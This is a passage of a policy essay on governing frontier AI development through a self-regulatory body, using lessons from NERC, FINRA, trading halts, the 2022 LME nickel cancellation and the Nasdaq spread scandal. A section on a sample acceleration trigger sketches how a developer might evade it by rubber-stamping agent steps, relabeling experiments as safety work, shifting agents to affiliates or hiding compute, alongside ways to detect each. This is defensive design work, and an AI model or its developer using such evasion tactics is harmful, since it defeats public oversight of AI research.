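In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied 16 rules at four agencies and found that they took about four years on average to complete, ranging from one year to nearly fourteen. In 2012 the GAO found that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration took more than seven years on average to issue a workplace safety standard between 1981 and 2010, and that the fastest took 15 months.

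NERC looks quicker by comparison. Even its slow average of 21.7 months in 2010, plus six months for FERC's approval as in the physical-security case, comes to about 28 months. But NERC was often revising existing standards, while a workplace safety standard can impose new costs on whole industries and has to survive their lawsuits. Neither group of rules is a random sample, because the GAO selected its 16 as case studies and the four in the table are well-known cases. The figures make it plausible that SROs are faster on average, but they cannot show by how much.

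Agencies also have quicker methods than ordinary rulemaking. They can skip public comment if they have good cause, and some can issue orders to particular companies. In October 2025 the Secretary of Energy told FERC to consider national rules for connecting data centers and other large customers to the grid. On June 18, 2026, FERC instead ordered six regional grid operators to justify their existing rules or propose new ones. All six had filed proposals by December 1, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026), and the public could then comment on them.

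The economists Jeff Makholm and Laura Olive doubt that this will work. Mondaq's *“Large Loads”—Meaning Data Centers—Won’t Wait* (2026) summarizes their argument that FERC avoided the normal comment period to save time, and that the grid operators are neither independent nor disinterested. The second objection applies equally to an SRO, because both FERC and an SRO save time by having organizations with a stake in the outcome write the first draft.

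### What the fast rules had in common

All four problems came to light through a visible incident, so an incident alone does not produce a fast rule. The 2011 freeze blacked out homes across several states, and NERC still dropped its project. AI research could speed up for months without even causing a visible incident.

Pressure from the supervising agency better explains how quickly rules get written. The SEC's chairman called in the exchanges within days, and FERC gave NERC 90 days to write the security standard. FERC put no such pressure on NERC after the 2011 freeze, although it already had the power to order a standard. Deadlines have limits, since the SEC set one for the trade database and then let it slip.

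The fast rules were also narrow. The trading pause initially covered only the stocks in one index, and the security standard applied to a small number of substations. The winter standards affected power plants across the country, required expensive equipment and led to disputes about exemptions. NERC divided its work on computing loads for this reason. The first standards cover topics such as providing data for engineering studies, communicating with grid operators and recording disturbances, and FERC expects a plan for the rest by March 1, 2027. FERC had earlier let NERC file the solar and wind standards in three stages, and NERC filed the second on November 4, 2025 (FERC, 2026).

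The computing-load standards probably moved slowly at first because they were a new kind of rule. Reliability standards have traditionally applied to the companies that run the grid and have to plan for customers' demand, not to the customers themselves. Nelson Mullins' *Could Data Centers Become the Next NERC-Regulated Entities?* (2026) says this may be FERC's first attempt to place such duties directly on a class of customers. Most of an AI body's early rules would be new in the same way.

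An AI body should therefore start with small rules that expire. If research agents began planning experiments without people, the body could require developers to log those experiments for six months while it wrote the permanent rule. Developers would have less reason to fight a temporary logging rule than a permanent limit on research.

The statute should also address the delay before anyone starts writing a rule, which was the longest stage in three of the four cases. It could set a trigger, a measured condition fixed in advance that obliges or permits the body to act. For example, if AI led more than half of the research at any developer, the body would have 60 days to file a rule or publish its reasons for not filing one. A committee could then no longer drop the subject by ranking it a low priority.

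### Whether the supervisor should be able to rewrite rules

In 2010, FERC and the electricity industry disagreed about how far FERC could go in shaping a standard. NERC and several trade associations claimed that FERC's order of that March would let it dictate the content of standards, and that its hundreds of detailed instructions did not give NERC's expertise the "due weight" that the statute requires. FERC replied that NERC could choose a different solution if it was equally effective, but could not choose to do nothing. It added that it could give no weight to expertise that NERC had failed to explain in its filings.

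The balloting process is one argument for giving the supervising agency the final say on a rule's text. If a rule needs two thirds of the weighted vote, companies that dislike it can delay it for years, and an agency that cannot change the draft can only send it back. The horseracing decisions also make it legally safer to let the agency change the text.

The argument against letting an agency write or replace standards itself is that it may lack the necessary technical knowledge. If it misunderstands how a grid works, its standard could cause the failure it was meant to prevent, and the same could happen with a rule about training runs. Companies might also stop lending their best engineers to drafting teams if the agency regularly replaced what those engineers wrote. First and Faugust say that FERC itself prefers to agree on the problem with NERC and the industry before drafting starts.

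The power to rewrite standards would have made little difference in the winter case, because FERC could have ordered a standard at any time after the 2011 freeze and did not. It would have been more useful in 2024, when voters kept rejecting a standard that FERC had ordered, but the trustees' power to bypass the voters was enough. That power works only if the trustees are willing to overrule the industry. If a majority of an AI body's board sided with the developers, only the agency could break the deadlock.

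Letting the agency write a rule itself, but only after the SRO has failed to, would answer most of both sides' concerns. The agency would order a rule and give the SRO, say, 60 days to write it. If the SRO filed nothing, or filed a rule that ignored the order, the agency could issue its own text at once and take comments afterwards. That text would lapse when the agency approved a replacement from the SRO, so the developers' engineers would still have a reason to write a better one. Congress would have to authorize this procedure explicitly, because going through ordinary rulemaking first could take the agency another year or more.

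## Stopping or slowing activity in an emergency

A rule that takes 60 days to write could still come too late if a developer's research sped up within weeks. For such cases, a body needs the power to stop or slow activity under its existing rules. It can set an automatic trigger, let a person on duty give orders, or leave the decision to its board or executives.

### Automatic trading halts

On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell by 22.6%. A year later the US exchanges introduced circuit breakers, rules that stop all stock trading when prices fall by a set amount. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, a broader index, falls 7% below the previous day's close. It stops for another 15 minutes at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%.

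The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. The exchanges and FINRA, with advisers from large trading firms, reviewed these halts in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
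| March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

On March 16 the halt came one second after the market opened, before most of the stocks in the index had started trading. Exchanges stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities each time. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where futures on the index trade, was not connected to the automatic signal. Its staff joined a conference call and stopped trading manually about a minute late, after some 4,400 contracts had traded.

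The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to calm the market without causing harm, since price swings subsided after trading resumed. This conclusion is weaker evidence than the record of the halts' timing, because nobody can know how the market would have behaved on those days without halts, central banks were intervening that month, and the reviewers were judging their own rules.

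The exchanges needed several attempts to set the thresholds. The original rules set them in Dow points, and the lower threshold of 250 points equaled a 12% fall in 1988. Exchanges raised it to 350 points in 1997, but the index had risen so much that 350 points was only a 4.5% fall when trading first stopped that October. SEC staff found that the market had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945. The exchanges then switched to percentages and set the lowest threshold at 10%, which proved too high in May 2010, when the Dow fell about 9% within minutes and trading continued. They adopted the present levels in 2012. An AI body should expect to get its first thresholds wrong too, and a threshold in fixed units, such as hours of agent work, would become outdated as quickly as the 350 points did.

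Some critics also feared a "magnet effect", in which traders rush to sell as prices approach a threshold and make a halt more likely. The MWCB Working Group found no sign of it at 7% or 13%. On March 11, for example, the index fell by 6.07% and then recovered without reaching 7%. But a few days in one month are weak evidence, and an AI developer that expected a limit on its research would have an obvious reason to hurry.

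### Power cuts ordered from a control room

When demand exceeds supply on a power grid, generators slow down and the frequency of the current drops below its normal 60 hertz. If it stays too low, power plants disconnect to protect their equipment, which makes the shortage worse. Grid operators can prevent this by cutting off some customers.

NERC's standards require these operators to act to keep their part of the grid reliable, and to give orders to other companies if necessary. A power plant or local utility must obey unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements. The operator on duty doesn't have to ask NERC, FERC or a board of directors first.

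The standards also apply in Texas, where power plants failed across the state during the freeze of February 2021. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the state's main grid, ordered the first power cuts at 1:20 a.m. on February 15. More plants failed within the hour, and the frequency stayed below 59.4 hertz for four minutes and 23 seconds, according to ERCOT figures reported by S&P Global (2021). If it had stayed below that level for nine minutes, more plants could have disconnected. *2021 Cold Weather*, a NERC presentation by Coleman, gives the lowest frequency as 59.3 hertz.

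In February 2021, grid operators ordered power cuts for nearly three days to avoid a blackout of the whole system, and the cuts in Texas peaked at 20,000 megawatts, according to FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021). The cuts affected more than 4.5 million people, according to FERC's *Final Report on February 2021 Freeze Underscores Winterization Recommendations* (2021). Utilities also cut power to some natural gas facilities that supplied power plants, which made the shortage worse, so anyone ordering an emergency shutdown needs a list, prepared in advance, of what must keep running.

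The authority to stop or slow activity is not enough if operators do not recognize an emergency. The task force on the 2003 blackout concluded that cutting about 1,500 megawatts of load around Cleveland and Akron might have prevented it. FirstEnergy's operators had the authority to order the cut but did not see the need.

### NERC's alerts and FINRA's temporary orders

NERC itself cannot order a power cut. When it learns of a danger that no standard covers, it can send companies an alert at one of three levels. An advisory only informs them. A recommendation proposes specific steps, and companies must report what they have done in response. An essential actions alert also requires a report, and NERC's trustees must approve the alert before NERC sends it.

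Companies have to respond to NERC's two higher levels of alert but don't have to take the steps in them, because an alert is not a reliability standard. NERC issued its first essential actions alert, about preparing for winter, in May 2023. An AI body could use alerts when it had a warning but no proof, since companies would lose little more than the time to reply if the alert was wrong. But it could not rely on alerts to stop a developer that stood to gain by continuing.

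FINRA can use a temporary cease-and-desist order to make a firm or broker stop certain conduct while the main case continues. It can seek one only for listed violations, such as fraud, unauthorized trading and misuse of customers' assets. Its staff must show that they are likely to win the main case and that waiting would probably cause investors significant harm. The firm can ask the SEC to review the order, but it stays in force unless the SEC suspends it.

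These orders can take almost a month, which is slow for an emergency. FINRA normally holds a hearing within 15 days of notifying the firm, and the panel has another 10 days to decide after it receives the transcript. The orders also require a rule violation, so a similar power would not help an AI body against a developer whose research had accelerated dangerously but legally.

### Silver in 1980

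Silver cost about $6 an ounce at the start of 1979 and about $50 in mid-January 1980. Two Texas oil heirs, Nelson Bunker Hunt and William Herbert Hunt, had bought enormous amounts with their partners, as metal and as futures contracts (agreements to buy or sell at a later date). On January 7 the Commodity Exchange in New York (COMEX) announced limits on the size of traders' positions. On January 21 its board barred traders from opening new contracts, though they could still close existing ones. The Chicago Board of Trade introduced a similar restriction. By January 22 silver had fallen to about $34.

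The restriction hurt traders who had bet on a rising price, because they could only sell, and the only remaining buyers were traders closing bets on a falling price. The Hunts complained that members of the exchanges' boards, or the firms they worked for, had bet on a falling price and profited from the rule. The exchanges argued in their defense that the Hunts controlled so much silver that sellers might be unable to deliver, and that defaults by those sellers could bring down brokers.

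In 1988 a jury found that the Hunts had conspired to manipulate the price of silver. The verdict supports the exchanges' view of the danger, but it did not settle why board members had voted as they did, because a necessary rule can still enrich the people who adopt it. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which supervises the exchanges, had already responded to the silver episode in 1981 by telling them to limit speculators' positions in advance in all futures markets.

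### Nickel in 2022

The London Metal Exchange (LME) is a profit-making company that also has a legal duty to keep its markets orderly. On March 7, 2022, the price of nickel on the exchange rose from just under $30,000 a tonne to more than $50,000. Traders who had bet on a lower price, including the Chinese metals company Tsingshan, stood to lose huge sums. Some of them bought nickel to limit their losses, which pushed the price up further.

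The exchange had price bands, electronic limits that reject trades too far from the recent price. The staff in Hong Kong who watched the market overnight believed their main job was to let genuine trades through, according to the *Final Notice* (2025) of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the exchange's British regulator. They widened the bands repeatedly and switched them off at 4:49 a.m. London time. By 6:08 a.m. the price had risen from $60,000 to $101,365.

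Nobody had instructed the Hong Kong staff to call senior managers if the price kept rising. A board member happened to wake at about 5:30 and saw the price on his phone. The exchange suspended trading at 8:15 and at 12:05 canceled all nickel trades made since midnight, which were worth about $12 billion, according to the High Court's *Elliott Associates and Jane Street Global Trading v The London Metal Exchange* (2023).

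The investment firm Elliott said it lost $456 million in profits when the London Metal Exchange canceled nickel trades, and the trading firm Jane Street claimed $15 million. Neither firm was a member of the exchange. They argued that the cancellation was unlawful, and the court had to decide whether the exchange had acted to favor one group of traders over another. *London Metal Exchange Triumphs in Lawsuit Over Canceled Nickel Trades* (Tobin and Desai, 2023) quotes Jane Street's view that markets need confidence that "trades entered in good faith are respected".

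The exchange said it had acted to save the whole market. Its clearing house, which guarantees every trade, collects money from members to cover possible losses. According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *R (Elliott Associates) v London Metal Exchange* (2024), at a nickel price of about $80,000, members would have had to pay another $19.75 billion by 9:00 that morning. The exchange expected at least five members to default and thought four others might. The clearing house would then have had to buy nickel to close the defaulters' positions, driving the price up and causing more defaults.

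Managers also considered letting the trades stand but calculating the payments from Monday's closing price, which would have required only $570 million. The clearing house refused because this would have left it with too little money to cover its real risk. Elliott argued that this plan was the obvious alternative, and the plan is the best evidence for the view that the exchange had a choice.

The High Court ruled in November 2023 that the exchange had acted lawfully and in the interest of the market as a whole rather than one group. It accepted that the exchange had no time to consult the traders who would lose. The Court of Appeal dismissed Elliott's appeal in October 2024, and the Supreme Court refused to hear the case in January 2025, according to the London Metal Exchange. The Court of Appeal accepted that Elliott's contracts were a form of property but held that they had always been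 subject to the exchange's power to cancel them, as Linklaters' *Where public law and commercial contracts collide* explains.

In March 2025 the FCA fined the exchange £9,245,900 for poor controls, training and procedures for alerting managers, not for the cancellation. This was the FCA's first fine against a British investment exchange. The exchange also took more than two months to tell the FCA that staff had switched off the price bands, although the FCA did not accuse it of deliberate deception. According to Clifford Chance's *FCA LME fine highlights disorderly market control weaknesses* (2025), the exchange pointed out that the FCA had not found that the controls could have prevented the disorder. The exchange has since limited daily price changes to 15%.

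The courts therefore cleared the exchange of acting for an improper purpose, but its decision still spared members from paying, at the expense of outsiders. An AI body that stopped one developer could face the same accusation, because the developer's rivals would benefit whatever the body's motive.

### What fast action requires

Fast action depends on a measurement that everyone accepts. Traders who disliked the halts in March 2020 could not dispute the 7% fall in the S&P 500 that triggered them. British law did not define a disorderly market, so the LME's managers had to debate whether nickel trading had become disorderly on March 7, 2022. They decided that it had not, although the price rose by more than 65% that day.

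Someone on duty must also already have the authority to act. ERCOT's operators had it, while the LME's overnight staff could switch off a safeguard but not suspend the market. An AI body would need an officer available at all hours, with written instructions on when to call the supervising agency.

The rules should define the action before an emergency occurs. A 15-minute halt applies to everyone and doesn't require anyone to choose winners and losers. At the LME, managers met for 52 minutes to choose among options that would have moved billions of dollars between groups. They may have chosen well, but those who lost money had good reason to ask why they made that choice.

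An end date on an emergency stop limits the damage from a mistake and gives the body a deadline for finding a better solution. Trading halts last only minutes unless prices have fallen by 20%. The LME closed its nickel market without a fixed end date and reopened it eight days later, once banks had arranged support for Tsingshan.

Finally, someone outside the body should review the decision while it can still be changed. Elliott's case took almost three years, far too long to correct an error in a volatile market. British law also protects the exchange from paying damages for its regulatory decisions unless it acts in bad faith or violates human rights. This lets an exchange act without fear of ruin, but it makes quick review more important.

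### Whether acceleration evidence fits

Evidence of acceleration meets the first requirement poorly. A separate company calculates the S&P 500 every second, while METR needed eleven weeks to make a rough estimate of Anthropic's pace. Anthropic's automation index also depends on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The LME had a similar problem in the nickel crisis, which was caused mainly by large private positions that the exchange could not see. It now requires weekly reports on them.

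A power grid can collapse in minutes, but Claude's share of Anthropic's research rose over months, so a frontier AI body that responded within a few days of a monthly measurement could still be useful. If the speed of research later doubled every few weeks, monthly measurements would no longer be enough.

Uncertainty about whether a warning is real should determine how severe an automatic action may be. Suppose a temporary limit causes harm *C* and would prevent harm *H* if the warning is real. The limit is worth imposing if the probability that the warning is real exceeds *C*/*H*. If *H* is 20 times *C*, any probability above 5% is enough. Nobody can estimate *H* reliably, but the formula shows why a body can act on weak evidence if its action does little harm and is reversible. Shutting down a developer's research for six months would need much stronger evidence and a deliberate decision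 by officials.

### A sample trigger

The following trigger illustrates how the parts fit together, and its numbers would need testing before anyone used them. It relies on two measures because either one can be misleading on its own.

| Part | Illustrative terms |
|---|---|
| Share of research led by AI | The body's staff rate 400 randomly chosen pieces of a developer's research work each month. AI led at least 50% of them in two consecutive months. |
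| Pace of research | Embedded evaluators estimate that the developer is improving its models at least twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. |
| If either measure is met | The developer reports weekly for 90 days. |
| If both are met | For 30 days, the developer may use no more computing power for automated research than in the first of the two months. Safety work may continue at its earlier level. |
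| Authority | The duty officer sends the finding to the supervising agency, where an official confirms or rejects the limit within two business days. |
| End | The limit expires after 30 days. The agency may renew it once, with published reasons. |
| Review | A panel without employees of any developer decides a challenge within ten days. |
| Missing records | If the developer does not supply the records for a measure, the measure counts as met. |

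The weekly reports could start automatically if the agency had already approved the list of records. The limit on computing power requires an official's approval because courts might not let a private body impose it alone.

Anthropic would probably have met the pace measure in October 2026, based on METR's central estimate, but not the measure of Claude's share of its research. That share was 26% in August and would reach 50% around February 2027 if it kept rising by about four points a month.

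**A false alarm.** Chance alone could cause one. With a sample of *n* pieces of work and a true share *s*, the standard error, or typical sampling error, is

standard error = √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*)

For a true share of 47% and a sample of 400, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points. The sampled share would reach 50% about 12% of the time in any one month, but only about 1.3% of the time in two given months in a row. Requiring a second sample delays action by a month, and it does not help if the staff make the same mistake in both months.

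A mistaken limit is more likely to result from a misleading cause than from bad luck. Suppose a developer spends January and February moving old programs to new computers, with AI agents doing most of this routine work. The samples show that AI led 54% and then 52% of research. Meanwhile, new chips double the pace at which the developer's models improve. Both measures are met, and the agency confirms the limit. The developer appeals, and the panel finds that the chips explain most of the faster pace, so it lifts the limit on the twelfth day.

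If the developer had been increasing its computing power for automated research by 10% a month, it would be using 21% more in March than in January. By returning to January's level for 12 days, it would lose about two days' worth of computing power at March's level. This is a real loss, but much smaller than the loss from stopping all research.

Suppose another developer learns in early February that AI led 52% of its research in January. It has a month to avoid the limit. Managers tell researchers to approve every step their agents propose, so that the work looks closely directed and the rating drops. The developer also moves some agents to a subsidiary and relabels experiments as safety work.

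The body could detect much of this from records it already receives. If logs show that researchers approve nearly every proposal within five seconds, staff should still rate the work as led by AI. If the share of computing power used for safety jumps from 6% to 20% in a month, the company would need to explain why. The limit must cover all affiliates and all models, because researchers can switch models quickly, as OpenAI's researchers did when the company restricted Astra.

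The developer might instead rush to expand its research before the limit began, which would be AI's version of the magnet effect. If it raised its computing power by 60% in February, a limit based on that month would reward the increase, so the sample trigger uses January's level.

Evasion using hidden computing power would be the hardest to find. A developer could run agents in its own data center, which cloud companies' reports would not cover, and leave them out of its logs. The local utility's meter would record the extra electricity, but not whether it powered research agents or a model serving customers.

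## Keeping the body from serving its members

An AI body with good evidence and strong emergency powers could still use them to benefit its members, or not use them at all. FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, failed in this way in the early 1990s, when dealers on a stock market it owned avoided competing on price.

### The missing eighths

The market was Nasdaq, then the second largest in the United States. Each dealer posted a price at which it would buy a share and a higher price at which it would sell. The gap between the best buying price and the best selling price, called the inside spread, is a cost to investors. Most prices moved in eighths of a dollar, so the gap could be as small as 12.5 cents.

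Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, examined 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks. In 70 of them, including Apple, dealers almost never posted prices in odd eighths, such as $20⅛ or $20⅜. Without odd eighths, the spread could not fall below 25 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them before prices moved would lose at least $250, compared with $125 at the smallest possible spread. Trading volume and other common explanations for wide spreads did not account for the pattern.

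Newspapers reported the study on May 26 and 27, 1994. Christie, Harris and Schultz (1994) found in *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* that dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft began using odd eighths on May 27, and that average spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half. Publicity may not have been the only cause, since the SEC (1996), which investigated the NASD after the study appeared, reported that a senior NASD executive had urged dealers at a May 24 meeting to narrow their spreads.

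Economists disagreed about whether the dealers had colluded. *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes* explains the missing prices by preference trading, in which a broker sends orders to a chosen dealer who matches the best price anyone has posted. Posting a better price then brings a dealer little extra business. This probably explains part of the pattern, but the SEC found that the same dealers used odd and even eighths about equally on Instinet, a private trading system whose prices the public could not see. Traders also testified that they phoned dealers to complain when they narrowed a spread, and some dealers refused to trade with those who did. The Justice Department found no evidence of an express agreement among all the dealers, but the SEC concluded that the practice harmed investors whether or not there was one.

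### What the NASD knew

The NASD had learned of the practice four years before the study. At a meeting of its Trading Committee in June 1990, with NASD staff present, one member called avoiding narrow spreads an "ethic", and others said that breaking it would bring phone calls. The committee left the matter to a traders' association. In June 1992 a senior executive sent the NASD's top managers a memo that described the missing odd eighths and the peer pressure, and recommended protecting dealers who competed on price. The NASD did not investigate either time. After the 1994 study appeared, it publicly denied the problem and paid for research to discredit the findings. One contract with an outside economist let it block publication of his results for $1,000.

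The SEC blamed much of this on who ran the NASD. Member firms always had a majority on its board, and dealers dominated the committees that developed trading rules. Local committees of members decided which cases the staff could bring, judged those cases and admitted new firms. The NASD also had a commercial motive because it owned Nasdaq. It treated wide spreads as a weakness in competing with the New York Stock Exchange, though they were also a sign that its members might be breaking the law.

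The dealers' influence also affected whom the NASD pursued. Dealers disliked an automatic system that forced them to fill small orders at their posted prices, and they complained about the firms that used it most. The NASD made those firms an enforcement priority but was lax in enforcing the rule that dealers must honor their posted prices. The SEC did not say any particular case was unjustified, but the imbalance shows that capture can lead to harsh enforcement against the members' rivals as well as weak enforcement against the members.

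The SEC accepted some responsibility. Its own 1963 study had described dealers who shared information about customers, blackballed competitors and let committees set wide spreads. Three decades later, two outside researchers with price data raised the alarm before the SEC did. The SEC then needed its legal powers to find out how the practice worked, and its staff listened to thousands of hours of recordings from traders' phone lines.

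### The reforms

In November 1994 the NASD asked a committee led by former senator Warren Rudman to review how it was run. The committee recommended separating regulation from the stock market and giving the public at least half the seats on the boards. By 1996 the NASD had a board with a non-industry majority. It had moved regulation and the market into separate subsidiaries, each with equal numbers of industry and non-industry directors, and had balanced several important committees in a similar way. In a settlement with the SEC, it agreed that members would no longer decide which cases its staff could bring. It also agreed to spend $100 million over about five years on surveillance and more staff.

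Another reform, effective January 1997, added the prices that dealers posted on systems such as Instinet to Nasdaq's public display (Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb, 2003). Dealers could no longer offer one another better prices on those systems than they showed the public. This reform relied less than the others on the NASD's willingness to punish its members.

### How strictly an SRO will enforce its rules

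DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2005), in *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight*, model an SRO that cares only about its members' welfare. A customer hires a broker to make an investment but cannot see how it turns out. The broker can report a poor result and keep the difference. The main variables are:

- *p*, the probability that someone investigates a report of a poor result
- *f*, the fee the customer pays a broker who reports a good result
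- *c*, the cost of an investigation, which is higher for the government than for the SRO because the government has less information

Fines keep brokers honest only if someone investigates often enough. Otherwise, customers have to offer brokers a high fee for reporting a good result. The SRO's members receive these fees, so it prefers fewer investigations than customers do. It still wants some, because customers would stay away if the fees took nearly all their gains.

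Van Koten and Ortmann (2014), in *Self-Regulatory Organizations Under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, put numbers into the model. In one of their cases, an investment returns 200 a quarter of the time and 20 otherwise. A broker who lies about a good result keeps 180, unless an investigation leads to a fine that takes all of it. Brokers dislike risk, so their satisfaction grows with the square root of what they earn. The lowest fee that keeps a broker honest is then

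*f* = 180(1 − *p*)²

An investigation costs 10 if the SRO does it and 40 if the government does. The table shows three policies the SRO could choose. The members' payoff is an index that reflects the fee and the number of customers who hire a broker.

| Reports the SRO investigates | Fee | Members' payoff if the government stays out | Government's best response | Members' payoff after that response |
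|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 10 | Investigate 67% | 8 |
| 32% | 83 | 17 | Investigate another 32% | 10 |
| 67% | 20 | 11 | Do nothing | 11 |

Without a government, the SRO would investigate 32% of reports, because that gives its members the highest payoff. If the government can step in, the SRO does better by investigating 67%, just enough to keep the government out. Customers get the level of enforcement the government would have chosen, at the SRO's lower cost.

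This good result depends on the government's own costs. In this example, customers' average return after paying fees and the cost of government investigations is

65 − 45(1 − *p*)² − 0.75*pc*

The return is highest when *p* = 1 − *c*/120. A government whose investigations cost 40 would choose a rate of 67%, and the SRO has to match it. If they cost 55, the rate falls to 54%. At about 82, it falls to 32%, the rate the SRO would have chosen anyway, so the threat of government action has no effect. The figures depend on the assumptions, but in general, the more an intervention costs the supervisor, the less an SRO has to do to prevent one.

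Congress therefore cannot use an AI body as a substitute for expertise in government. If the supervising agency would need a year and a team of consultants to examine one developer, developers would know that such examinations would be rare. The agency needs its own evaluators, computers for testing and direct access to the developers.

Delegation can also erode that expertise. A commentary from the Mercatus Center, a think tank that generally favors free markets, argues that the SEC loses touch with the securities industry when FINRA writes the rules, examines firms and disciplines them. The agency supervising an AI body could limit this loss by doing some inspections itself every year, even if it had no complaints about the body's work.

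Van Koten (2015), in *Self-regulatory organizations under the shadow of governmental oversight*, shows that the favorable result also depends on the government seeing the SRO's policy before choosing its own, as DeMarzo and colleagues assume. If both chose at the same time in the example above, the only pair of choices that neither would want to change is for the SRO to investigate nothing and the government to investigate 67% of reports at four times the cost. The agency therefore needs regular figures on how often the body investigates its members, and the freedom to act on those figures.

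Evidence for the model comes mainly from a laboratory. Van Koten and Ortmann had 168 people in Prague play the SRO or the government for ten rounds, usually with the payoffs in a table like the one above. By the last rounds, 50% to 60% of pairs reached the predicted outcome, compared with the 11% expected from random choices. Those playing the government usually made the best response, but those playing the SRO often failed to anticipate it. The results support the model's logic but can't show that real regulators weigh payoffs so neatly. NERC's record fits the model better than the experiment alone would suggest. NERC wrote its security standard within a deadline from FERC but dropped its first winter standard when FERC applied no pressure.

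An SRO can even weaken other forms of discipline. DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2007) find in *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* that SRO investigations can replace the reputational damage that would otherwise punish cheating, which can leave customers worse off. An AI developer's customers and investors might ask fewer questions once an official body had approved its models.

### The dispute over NERC

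Capture can happen without a hidden practice like the one on Nasdaq. Macey, Welton and Wiseman argued in *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era* (2024) that NERC has an incumbency bias, meaning its structure favors the companies and technologies already in place.

Macey and colleagues argue that self-regulation made more sense when a single regulated monopoly ran most of the electricity system in each area. The monopoly could charge its customers for investments in reliability and earn a profit on them. It also had reason to watch its neighbors, because a failure on their lines could spread to its own. Competition since the 1990s has made it harder to tell which company is to blame for a failure. NERC's experts know most about large power plants that run constantly or start up when demand is high, but a grid with more wind and solar power also needs batteries and customers who agree to use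 less at certain times. Macey and colleagues say that outdated standards help justify market rules that favor fossil fuels, and they want more direct government oversight. They accept that industry expertise remains the best argument for NERC.

First and Faugust give a more favorable account. They describe how NERC moved from rigid rules to risk-based methods while FERC kept meaningful control. They also note that section 215 requires NERC to be independent while giving the industry fair representation and balancing its interests. NERC has since written standards for solar plants, wind farms and batteries, which shows that it can adapt to new technology. But it wrote them after FERC ordered it to, so they are weaker evidence against the charge that it adapts late. First and Faugust are also FERC lawyers, so they are partly judging their own agency's supervision.

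In the late 1990s NERC led the work on a bill to give itself legal power, with support from utilities and other energy companies. Congress later enacted NERC's text almost word for word, and the resulting law doesn't let FERC write a standard itself. This history helps the critics' case, because it shows that an industry that drafts the statute for its own regulator can limit the supervising agency before the regulator exists.

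The same bias could affect an AI body even if everyone involved acted in good faith. Experts from today's developers might carefully measure the size of training runs, because their companies have made progress by making them larger, and overlook a small laboratory that uses a different method.

### Independent governors

FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, according to Thomas. A public governor cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm. If the industry governors vote together, they need only two public governors for a majority and one for a tie. A board of seven independent governors and five from the industry would have the same two-seat margin, and an eighth independent governor would raise it to three.

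The evidence that independent board majorities help is mixed. The NASD took enforcement more seriously after its reforms, but it also had more money for surveillance and was under pressure from the SEC, so the improvement can't all be credited to the new board. A public majority did not prevent FINRA's failures over Stanford and Madoff. NERC's trustees are independent of the companies that follow its standards, yet for 13 years they did not use their power to bypass industry voters. Independent governors can only help if they learn of a problem and are willing to act on it.

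Independence also matters below the board. Before 1996, the NASD's board included some representatives of investors and Nasdaq-listed companies, but dealers controlled the committees that did much of the work. An AI body would need an independent majority on any committee that defines measures of acceleration or decides which cases to pursue.

Thomas would require each new independent governor to win majority support from both the industry governors and the existing independent ones. He expects the industry to respect governors chosen this way. But on a board with five industry governors, three could block any candidate who seemed likely to be strict. A safer rule would let the industry governors question candidates and publish objections, but leave the vote to the independent governors.

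Thomas would also have developers elect the industry governors together, so that no company had a guaranteed seat to use for its own advantage. Companies with financial ties could still vote as a bloc. Google, for example, competes with Anthropic but also owns part of it. The statute could give companies with large stakes in one another a single shared vote, much as NERC gives a company and its affiliates one vote in each segment.

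### Money and staff

Companies that fund a regulator can threaten to cut its budget. Thomas's levy on computing power would weaken this threat, because no single developer could withhold the money. The Nasdaq case also suggests that the body should not own a business that depends on the industry's reputation. If it sold safety certificates, for instance, it would lose sales whenever it exposed a weakness in its own testing.

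Thomas wants permanent staff who are loyal to the body, with engineers on loan from the developers serving only on technical committees. Owning shares in a developer would give either group a conflict of interest. If an engineer on loan owns $5 million of her employer's shares, a decision that raises the company's value by 2% makes her $100,000 richer. Permanent staff should have to sell such shares before they start, and engineers on loan should not work on any decision about a particular company. The effect of hiring rules can't be separated from other influences in the histories of FINRA and NERC, so the case for these rules rests mainly on how much people could gain from a biased decision.

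### Publishing data and decisions

The Nasdaq case is strong evidence in favor of publication. The NASD's managers knew about the missing prices for years and did little, but spreads in several major stocks fell by almost half within days of the newspaper reports. The NASD also met with dealers that week, which may have contributed, but that meeting took place only after outside researchers had studied the problem.

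FINRA still reveals less than a government agency would have to. It is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request records from federal agencies. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, quotes a complaint by the US Chamber of Commerce that FINRA discloses very little about its governance, pay and budgeting. The Chamber represents businesses, so this criticism does not come only from people who want stricter regulation.

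Outsiders could not study AI acceleration as Christie and Schultz studied stock prices, because the developers keep most of the data. An AI body could publish every decision to impose, refuse or lift a limit, along with each governor's vote and the number of warnings it closed without action. It could release detailed measurements after a year or two, when they would be less useful to rivals. Until then, a few independent researchers could check the figures under a duty of confidentiality. This would not replace full publication, and the supervising agency should choose the researchers, because the body might pick friendly ones.

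### Override by the supervising agency

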